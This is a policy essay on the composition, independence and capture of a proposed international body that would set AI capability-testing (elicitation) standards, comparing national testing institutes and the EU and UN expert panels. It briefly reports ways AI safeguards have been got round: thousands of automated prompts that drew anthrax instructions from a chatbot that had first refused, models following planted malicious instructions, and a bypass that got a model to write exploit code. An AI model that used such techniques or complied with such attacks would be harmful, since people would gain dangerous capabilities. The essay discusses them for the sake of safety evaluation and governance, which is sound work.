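# Who should sit on an international body that sets AI capability-testing standards: composition, independence and capture

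## What an elicitation standard decides, and who knows how to write one

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release, and a few governments do the same. A test might check whether a model can break into a corporate network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. In September 2025, two civil-society groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, a campaign for an international agreement based on such tests. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are limits on AI capability, behaviour or use that states undertake not to let anyone cross.

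A limit on AI capability requires a way to measure it, and the results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Researchers use the term "capability elicitation" for the work of drawing out what a trained model can do. An elicitation standard would specify how much of that work, and what kind, an evaluator must do before reporting a model's capabilities. An international committee with a secretariat (the "technical body" from here on) would presumably write the standard and keep revising it. Most of the people who could write it well work for the companies under test, for a handful of government institutes, or for small evaluators that cannot work without the companies' permission.

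No international body with this task exists. The organisers of the Global Call outline a proposal for an impartial technical body modelled on organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It could develop standard auditing protocols and verify that systems from any company or country respect the red lines. The organisers think the international network of government testing institutes is well placed to help, and the network has already written some guidance on elicitation.

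The Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law held in London in December 2025, produced more detailed ideas. Its closed session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from AI companies. The organisers' summary, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, reports strong consensus for mandatory testing before release by evaluators fully independent of industry. Participants also wanted standards organisations, national regulators and government institutes to write shared international testing standards together. Under one proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to work out the technical criteria and check models against them. It is easy to agree that evaluators should be fully independent of industry but hard to find people who are, and neither the campaign nor the roundtable produced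 rules on who would sit on the body.

### What testers do to a model

A tester who asks a model a question once and records the reply has made little effort to find out what the model can do. Anyone who can use the model can also use most of the methods for getting better results. Testers can reword the prompt, add worked examples, or raise the reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works through a problem before it answers. They can connect the model to software (a "scaffold") that lets it run code, search the web, read the results and try again. They can also raise the token budget, which caps how many tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, the model may use on a task. A large budget allows one long attempt, in which the model explores and fixes its mistakes, or many short attempts, of which one may succeed.

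Other methods usually need the developer's help. Fine-tuning means training the model further, for instance on questions from the field under test. Removing safeguards matters because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, got anthrax instructions from a chatbot that had first refused, by using an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. Asking the developer for a version without safeguards is quicker, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that developers frequently supply one to its testing centre.

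Elicitation can also make a score too high. This happens when a tester tunes prompts on the same tasks used for scoring, so evaluators tune on one set of tasks and score on another. But they worry more about scores that are too low. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, said the institute had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

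### How much the effort changes the score

The clearest measurements come from AISI's work on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates each model's time horizon, here the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The best current models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

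AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an earlier experiment, run with the security company Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

Hacking might be a special case, and to some extent it is. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, took six models and compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, on test sets from several fields:

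| Test set | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
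| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The small gains in software engineering also need careful interpretation, because typical budgets there are already large. AISI puts the improvement on the same two software test sets at about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception, because every model levelled off within its usual small budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar split within security work. Success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking challenges, rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better on a defensive test set. A standard therefore needs a separate budget for each kind of task, rather than one for all red lines, and setting those budgets takes people who have run the tests.

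An elicitation standard decides more than how many tokens a model can use. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't. Deciding which condition is fair requires a judgement about the threat, though it can look like a detail of test software. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out at once whether the attack worked, while someone following instructions for a pathogen may not find out for weeks, if ever.

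One might hope to avoid the choice by testing until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple check for that. If y(B) is the success rate at the largest budget tested, B, the remaining growth is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treated anything under 1 as nearly flat. On the institute's hacking tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. The curve hadn't run out when the budget did. AISI has also chosen low budgets on purpose: its staff concede that a cap of 2.5 million tokens "artificially lowers success rates", and keep it because it lets them compare models on the same scale. That is a sensible reason for a research series and a poor one for a red line.

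### An invented example

Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model that solves 40% or more of a fixed set of hacking tasks. (All the numbers here are made up.) A model scores 28% at default settings and 46% with ten times the token budget. The treaty would forbid its release only if the test used the larger budget, so whoever sets the budget decides whether the developer may release the model.

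If success grows with the logarithm of the budget, as it roughly did in AISI's experiment, the model reaches 40% at about 4.6 times the default. It would therefore be legal under a standard of four times the default, where it scores 38.8%, but not under a standard of five times, where it scores 40.6%. I doubt any committee could show on technical grounds that five is right and four is wrong. On a set of 100 tasks with one attempt each, the statistical error would be about 5 points either way, so if a rule fixed the budget but not the number of tasks and repeats, some verdicts would depend on chance.

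There are two attempts to make the choice less arbitrary. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the whole curve of success against budget, which would be a large improvement for anyone who wants to understand a model. But a prohibition needs a yes-or-no answer, so the treaty would still have to specify which point on the curve counts. The other approach is to match the resources used for elicitation to those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that says this should be done. This seems to me the best principle on offer, but it gives no number until someone estimates those resources, and the reviewers noted that the policy lacked detail on what they were assumed to be.

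A figure written into the treaty would also become more lenient over time, without anyone voting to relax it. Tokens get cheaper, so more people can afford large budgets, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones did. This drift is the main argument for a standing body with power to revise the standard, and it means the choice of members matters for as long as the treaty lasts.

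### Who gains from which choice

A developer gains from light elicitation of its own model when a high score carries a penalty. AISI's safeguard tests carry no automatic penalty, and Xander Davies, who leads the team that runs them, describes companies fixing what his team finds and ending up with stronger systems. Once a score of 40% keeps a product worth billions off the market, the developer will have a strong reason to argue for four times the default budget, and competent engineers to make the argument.

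A state gains when testing is lenient towards its own companies and strict towards a rival's. It can seek this advantage without asking for separate rules. If one country's models do best with very long attempts and another's with many short ones, a technical-sounding preference for either method would favour one country over the other.

Large companies can gain from expensive tests that smaller competitors can't afford, though the size of this advantage depends on the test. In the AISI experiment with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in the institute's hacking suite would cost about $3,600, which anyone who can train a frontier model can afford. The hardest tests can cost far more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a benchmark built on unpublished software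 flaws. He told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. AISI's researchers also estimate that tasks that would take a person a week need billions of tokens.

Evaluators have their own interest in methods that only they can run. If the standard calls for a particular private task set or an unusual kind of expert testing, its provider will have customers for years. This interest is hard to police because the people who suggest such a method may be right that it's the best one.

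### Where the expertise sits in 2026

Developers hold most of the knowledge needed to write an elicitation standard. They have the models, the computing power, and the engineers who know how a model was trained and which settings suit it. Outsiders don't routinely get that information. The Star reports that even AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models are made. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce, or on vendors that companies pick. "Entirely" is a slight overstatement, because government institutes also run tests, but they too do so by agreement with the developers.

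AISI is the strongest of the government institutes. It has over 100 technical staff and £360 million in government backing, and it has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. It has no regulatory power. Salaries below senior leadership reach at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

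Its American counterpart is much smaller, although the leading American developers are nearby. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, including a government loan, and AISI's staff at more than three times the American centre's, which would give the centre perhaps 30 people. Its staff are skilled, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, but their independence is in doubt. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, and in November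 two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes.

The small private evaluators include METR, a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and Apollo Research, whose head, Marius Hobbhahn, wants outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. Access is their scarcest resource. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to get, often through a single connection that has usage limits and is shared with other testers. A few days was enough for only the lightest, automated tier of AISI's early testing plan, and the institute had low confidence that this tier would find a model's most advanced capabilities. The deepest tier took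 several weeks. Companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it.

These groups hire from the same pool of people. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the American centre, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A rule barring everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

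### Three kinds of member, two kinds of capture

A technical body could draw on this pool in three ways. An expert serving in a personal capacity speaks and votes without instructions from a government or employer. A state delegate represents a government and follows its instructions. An industry seat, with or without a vote, goes to someone who works for or represents the regulated companies. These roles differ in whom the member answers to and depend little on what the member knows. The same engineer could leave a developer for a government institute, attend as that government's delegate, later sit as an independent expert, and then return to industry and take an industry seat.

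Each arrangement leaves room for a conflict of interest, meaning a tie, financial or otherwise, that could bias a member's judgement or reasonably appear to. Members can cut some of these ties, but doing so can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was heading for $900 billion. Few candidates will give up a gain that large for a committee seat. Selling a stake also leaves in place ties to old colleagues and the prospect of a future job.

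Capture means steering a body towards the interests of those it should regulate. National capture means steering an international body towards the interests of one state or a few. With AI the two can easily coincide, because a standard that is lenient towards American developers would please both the companies and the US government. Neither kind of capture requires bribery or even bad faith. In the invented example, a committee that settles on four times the default budget will have respectable reasons, such as cost, comparability and the modest means of most criminals. A committee of honest sceptics might pick the same number. Outsiders can't tell from the standard which committee wrote it, so the safeguards have to apply to the members and the procedure, before anyone sees the number.

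## Government institutes as authors: the international network of AI testing institutes

Ten governments have already tried writing guidance on elicitation together. In July 2026 their testing institutes, which form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), finished *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models. The institutes come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Network is the nearest existing equivalent to a technical body of state delegates, but unusually, most of its members can run the tests themselves.

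The network's members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they removed "safety" from the name and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Evaluators don't have to follow the network's guidance.

China has its own AI testing institute but does not belong to the Network. The UN's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, has both Chinese and American members. A red line would have to bind Chinese developers, who by July 2026 made the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) that were best at hacking. Their government would be very unlikely to accept a testing standard that ten other governments, most of them American allies, had written without it. The Network's record is therefore good evidence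 of what friendly institutes can agree on, but not of what rivals could.

### Three sets of tasks and a log

The guide took about seven months. Members held workshops with researchers and companies in San Diego, published a list of agreed points in February 2026, and finished the text in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. The February list, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came with the question of what evaluators should prioritise when they can't try everything. Any elicitation standard would have to answer that question, but it remains open in the finished guide.

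Its most concrete advice is on keeping tuning apart from scoring, and the Network ranks the failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Evaluators should split a test set into three parts with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for seeing how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for trying out prompts and settings
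- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators keep unseen until they run the final test

The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and adds in a footnote that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. For a red line that footnote is important. Applied to the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite, the suggested split would leave between 14 and 21 for the final score. If a model's true success rate is 40% and it gets one attempt at each of n tasks, the standard error is

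$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}$$

which comes to 13 percentage points for 14 tasks and 11 points for 21. In the invented treaty of the previous section, less than two points separated a legal model from an illegal one. Getting the error down to one point would take 2,400 tasks. Repeated attempts reduce the part of the error that comes from the model's own randomness, but they can't correct for an evaluation set that happens to be easy. The Network does advise evaluators to calculate how many tasks they need before they start. For a prohibition, that calculation would be a large item in the budget.

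Evaluators should also record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one. They should report how much reasoning effort the model used and whether its safeguards were on. These requirements seem the most worth copying into a treaty, because a score doesn't show whether the evaluator gave up early. Someone with the full log can see how much effort the evaluator put in and repeat the last steps.

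The definition of elicitation is less helpful. According to the guide's glossary, elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities"; the evaluator should bring out capabilities to a level relevant to what the test is meant to measure. That is reasonable for a business that is choosing a customer-service chatbot and wants to know its typical performance. But when a test is used to enforce a red line, this definition leaves the decision to whoever states the test's purpose. One evaluator could report 28% for the invented model and another 46%, and both could show from their logs that they had followed the guide.

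The members also did not agree on a token budget or on a method for setting one. They say larger budgets mainly help in agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and refer readers to AISI's work. They leave open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice. In a piece summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute has since suggested that testers ration effort by deciding what decision the result will inform, starting with light tests, and going deeper if those show a signal. But light tests can miss the signal. Every model failed AISI's simulated network attack when its budget was small, so a light test that counted only completed attacks would have found nothing to follow up.

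### The tests it leaves out

The guide covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions that software can grade, drawn from existing test sets. It excludes agentic tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, expert assessments of professional-level work, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It also doesn't cover designing new tests or interpreting results.

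Those exclusions leave out most of the testing a red line would need. Agentic tests are needed to find out whether a model can break into a corporate network, and an uplift study is needed to find out whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, since a model that answers every virology exam question may still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. If a model passes because it refuses dangerous requests, the developer has shown only that the safeguards work on the prompts the tester tried. The guide is strongest on question-and-answer tests, which are the cheapest to run but the least similar to the harmful activities themselves.

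The members had a defensible reason for starting with automated tests. They wrote for third-party evaluators who are new to the work and will probably run those tests first. They note that much of the advice also applies to agents, and they plan to cover agentic capabilities next. For now, they refer readers to protocols from METR for agents and from RAND for uplift studies. The guide builds on a draft from NIST, and relying on one national agency's expertise has gone badly before, in encryption.

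### Who led the joint tests and who ran the models

Equal membership doesn't guarantee equal influence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports of the Network's three joint testing exercises to record whether each institute led the exercise, whether it designed new parts of the test, and whether it ran any models. The exercises were a pilot in November 2024, a test of several languages and of hacking in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. With ten institutes, and the United States absent from the last exercise, this gives 29 records. The table shows how often each institute did each of these things, out of the exercises in which it has a recorded role.

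| Institutes | Ran models | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore and the UK (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | none | 2 of 2 |
| Japan and the US (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | none | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | none | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | none | none |
| Kenya | none | none | 1 of 2 |
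| Canada | none | none | none |

In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, its staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform with its own scoring instructions. Kenya was one of four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

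Canada's position was close to Kenya's, which suggests that money does not explain the pattern. Canadian staff translated, labelled and analysed material in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking results, but there is no record of them running models either. Developers' secrecy cannot explain the pattern in the earlier exercises, because anyone with enough computing power can download the models used. The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, and Singapore's multilingual tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

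The division of labour may have affected quality. In the agent exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the grading. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili but had no control over the graders, and the Network has no Indian member to check the other two languages. However, the graders might have done badly on these languages whoever had built them, and Adan and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

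The study's reliance on documents alone limits what it can establish. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. Reports tend to describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the study can't distinguish unrecorded runs from runs that never happened. Above all, the documents can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in languages because that was a sensible use of their staff. Only interviews could settle that, and the researchers plan to conduct them.

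Even if everyone was content with this pattern, it matters for a technical body, because a member that has never run the test has to take the leaders' word for how a tenfold increase in budget affects the score. On a committee of ten, that member has a full vote but very little to base it on. Adan and colleagues would give each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one strand of the work. That is feasible for models anyone can download. With an unreleased model whose safeguards are off, each extra tester increases the risk of a leak, so developers and their governments would probably resist.

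### An institute that declares its interest

The American institute, CAISI, has been open about representing U.S. interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the centre will continue to work for sound measurement and will also "advocate for U.S. interests". Other governments presumably give their institutes similar instructions but say less about them. A delegation with such instructions would find it awkward to welcome China as a member, and China would have good reason to doubt a standard the delegation helped to write.

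CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the best evidence of how such an institute behaves when it tests a rival country's models. The White House's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to conduct and publish these evaluations. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates".

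The announcement drew objections. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who builds AI models, pointed out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. That is a fair complaint about the tone, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements, because an agent that strangers can hijack is a risk whether or not anyone built in a backdoor.

Another dispute concerns the choice of tests. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with models released only two months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI found that V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%.

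One explanation is that DeepSeek had prepared its model for the public tests, and another is that the private tests happen to suit American models. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the unflattering ones afterwards, but its selection could still have favoured one side from the start. Keeping questions private is good practice because a developer can't train on them, but it also prevents DeepSeek's engineers from checking the result.

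The centre also has a decent record of disclosure. It gave every model the same token budget, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's scores to check it was running the model properly. It admits that its figures on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its budget and scaffolding. It also published a result that favoured DeepSeek, reporting that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

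The elicitation was less even in July, when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that the institutes ran the closed American models with safeguards disabled, to measure the most those models could do. They ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and its overall hacking score is based on a single set of 41 tasks. It completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven. The difference in safeguards probably mattered little, since Kimi's own didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The smaller number of tests may have mattered more, and the institutes give its overall score a wider margin of error.

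A high score in these comparisons reflects well on a model, so an American institute that works hard to bring out everything an American model can do serves both science and the national interest. Those two aims would conflict if a high score meant the model had crossed a red line, and nothing CAISI has published so far shows how it would behave then.

Governments can also influence the record by choosing what to publish. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, a month after the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Accurate reports can still give a lopsided picture if a government publishes assessments of foreign models and withholds those of domestic ones.

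### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

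Anthropic and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, disagreed about what a successful attack on Fable 5's safeguards had shown. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. Sacks said the flaw was grave and amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the attack was a narrow trick that turned up minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

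Determining whether a bypass gives an attacker anything new is an elicitation problem, and Anthropic observes that governments have no agreed standard for when such a finding should make them act. A technical body could supply one. In June a single department made that decision, using legal powers in a way that Mayer Brown calls novel. Three earlier advisory opinions from the same department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as an 18-day suspension that the executive imposed and reversed at its own discretion.

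On its face, the order's licence requirement for every foreign person covered the testers at nine of the Network's ten member institutes. It would also cover any non-American staff of an international secretariat. A treaty could oblige the United States to exempt them. Without such a clause, the United States, which has the leading developers, could suspend the body's access to the models it was supposed to test, even on the day an unwelcome result was due.

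### Skills, clearance and borrowed access

The main argument for government institutes is that nobody else independent of the companies can do the job as well. In the Kimi K3 study, two of them ran leading American models with the safeguards off. They can also work with classified material. CAISI built some of its private tests with other federal agencies, and an expert without security clearance would have to judge a threat model for a biological attack without seeing much of the intelligence behind it. Governments pay the institutes' staff, so no developer can end their careers by cancelling a contract. The institutes have also agreed on a common text on elicitation, which no other group of states has done.

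The institutes have their own skilled staff and security clearances, but they depend on developers for access to models, and developers can withdraw it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American bodies had received it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist. Anthropic had given no public explanation. When the export controls ended in June, it had promised the US government expanded early access to its models.

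The reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI may have been a one-off. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports the British government's reply that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before. But AISI is the Network's coordinator and its strongest member. If early access comes to depend on nationality, AISI will get the most dangerous models only after their release, and prior access will go to the American institute, whose findings the White House can hold back.

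## Experts in a personal capacity: the EU and UN panels on AI

The staff of a government institute answer to a government. One common remedy is to appoint experts in a personal capacity, and two panels built that way began work in 2026. In February, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the "UN panel"). In June, the European Commission, the EU's executive, named 60 experts to the scientific panel that helps it enforce the EU's AI Act (the "EU panel"). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired part of the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models, is the only person on both panels.

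Neither panel can write a binding elicitation standard. The EU panel comes closer because, according to the European Commission, it gives advice on evaluating general-purpose models to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises those models. The UN panel summarises existing research and may not prescribe policy. Both panels' rules use the phrase "personal capacity" but add very different safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the phrase achieves by itself.

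### Who may sit on the EU panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 experts with two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have one to three nationals on the panel, though the minimum does not apply if a country has no qualified applicant. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, so at most 12 of the 60 experts can be nationals of other countries.

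During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence". The AI Act's definition of a provider covers far more companies than the few that train frontier models. Members must also declare any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close family, and update the declaration when something changes. The Commission must publish the declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

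The rule still allows some ties to developers. The bar applies only during the term, with no cooling-off period before or after, so an engineer could leave a developer and join the panel days later. The rule doesn't mention shares. A member who still held stock in a former employer would have to declare it, and the panel's secretariat would then decide how to manage the conflict. The rule also doesn't cover contracts between a developer and a member's employer.

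Marius Hobbhahn is in this position. He sits on the panel and runs Apollo Research, which can test unreleased models only by arrangement with the companies that make them. The Commission evidently reads the rule as allowing his membership. A stricter reading would have excluded most of the private evaluators.

### Sixty names

The panel has a good deal of hands-on experience, even though none of its members work for a developer. Besides Hobbhahn, it includes Hjalmar Wijk, lead author of a 2024 METR study that compared AI agents with human experts on the same AI research tasks. Maksym Andriushchenko has published well-known attacks on models' safeguards, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests safeguards. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. Most of the other members are academics, some of them in law, ethics or economics, fields that don't usually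 involve running agentic tests.

Nationality was probably a tighter constraint than independence. Of those six people, only Hobbhahn (German) and Wijk (Swedish) count towards the European four-fifths. The other four took a third of the 12 places open to outsiders, of which the Commission filled 11. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. We can't tell from a list of successful candidates whether the quota kept out anyone better. But a body that needed 20 people who had personally run elicitation experiments would struggle to find them under this formula, and an international body would face the same difficulty with 190 countries instead of 30.

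### What the Commission keeps

The experts are independent of AI companies, but they depend heavily on the Commission. It selects them and appoints the chair and vice-chair, whom the panel recommends by majority vote (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës are the first). The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts of interest. The panel can't adopt its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement.

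The Commission also assigns the work. For each task it can appoint a rapporteur, who leads, and two contributors. One of the regulation's introductory recitals gives this choice to the chair and the secretariat, but the operative article gives it to the Commission, which only has to consult the chair. If the AI Office asked for advice on elicitation, for example, three members who had run agentic tests would probably write something quite different from three lawyers, and the balance of the full panel of 60 would do little to make up for a poor choice.

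The Commission also takes possible conflicts of interest into account when it assigns tasks, so it can keep a former OpenAI researcher away from a question about OpenAI. This is the closest the regulation comes to recusal. It has no explicit rule on who must abstain when the whole panel votes, and leaves such matters to the rules of procedure.

Information is the real bottleneck. Suppose a rapporteur wants to check how hard a developer tried in its own tests, and asks for the log of every setting the company's engineers used and discarded. The request goes through these steps:

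1. At least a third of the panel (20 members, if all 60 seats are full) must authorise it.
2. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the log, and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, but the clock starts only once it considers the request complete.
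4. If it agrees, the Commission can require the company to hand over the log. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. The rapporteur and contributors get access for a limited time. The other 57 members don't, and the AI Office can still withhold the log if it foresees a security risk.

The EU panel's only power to act without being asked is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose model that it can send to the AI Office by majority vote. The AI Office must process the alert within two weeks but may close it without acting. Under the regulation, rapporteurs and contributors are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members are not paid for preparing alerts.

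Most of this is defensible for a panel that advises a regulator. The Commission has to answer in court for what it demands from companies, and giving 60 part-time experts access to trade secrets would create a serious risk of leaks. The arrangement would be much harder to defend for a body that sets the standard itself, because whoever held the Commission's role could influence the standard by choosing its authors and limiting their evidence, without instructing anyone. The EU's exclusion of developer employees loses less expertise when outsiders can see what those employees know, which this regulation allows when the AI Office agrees.

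### Forty people out of 2,600

Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks that created the UN panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he explains that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies but disagreed about their own influence over it. The developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and some administrative link to the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

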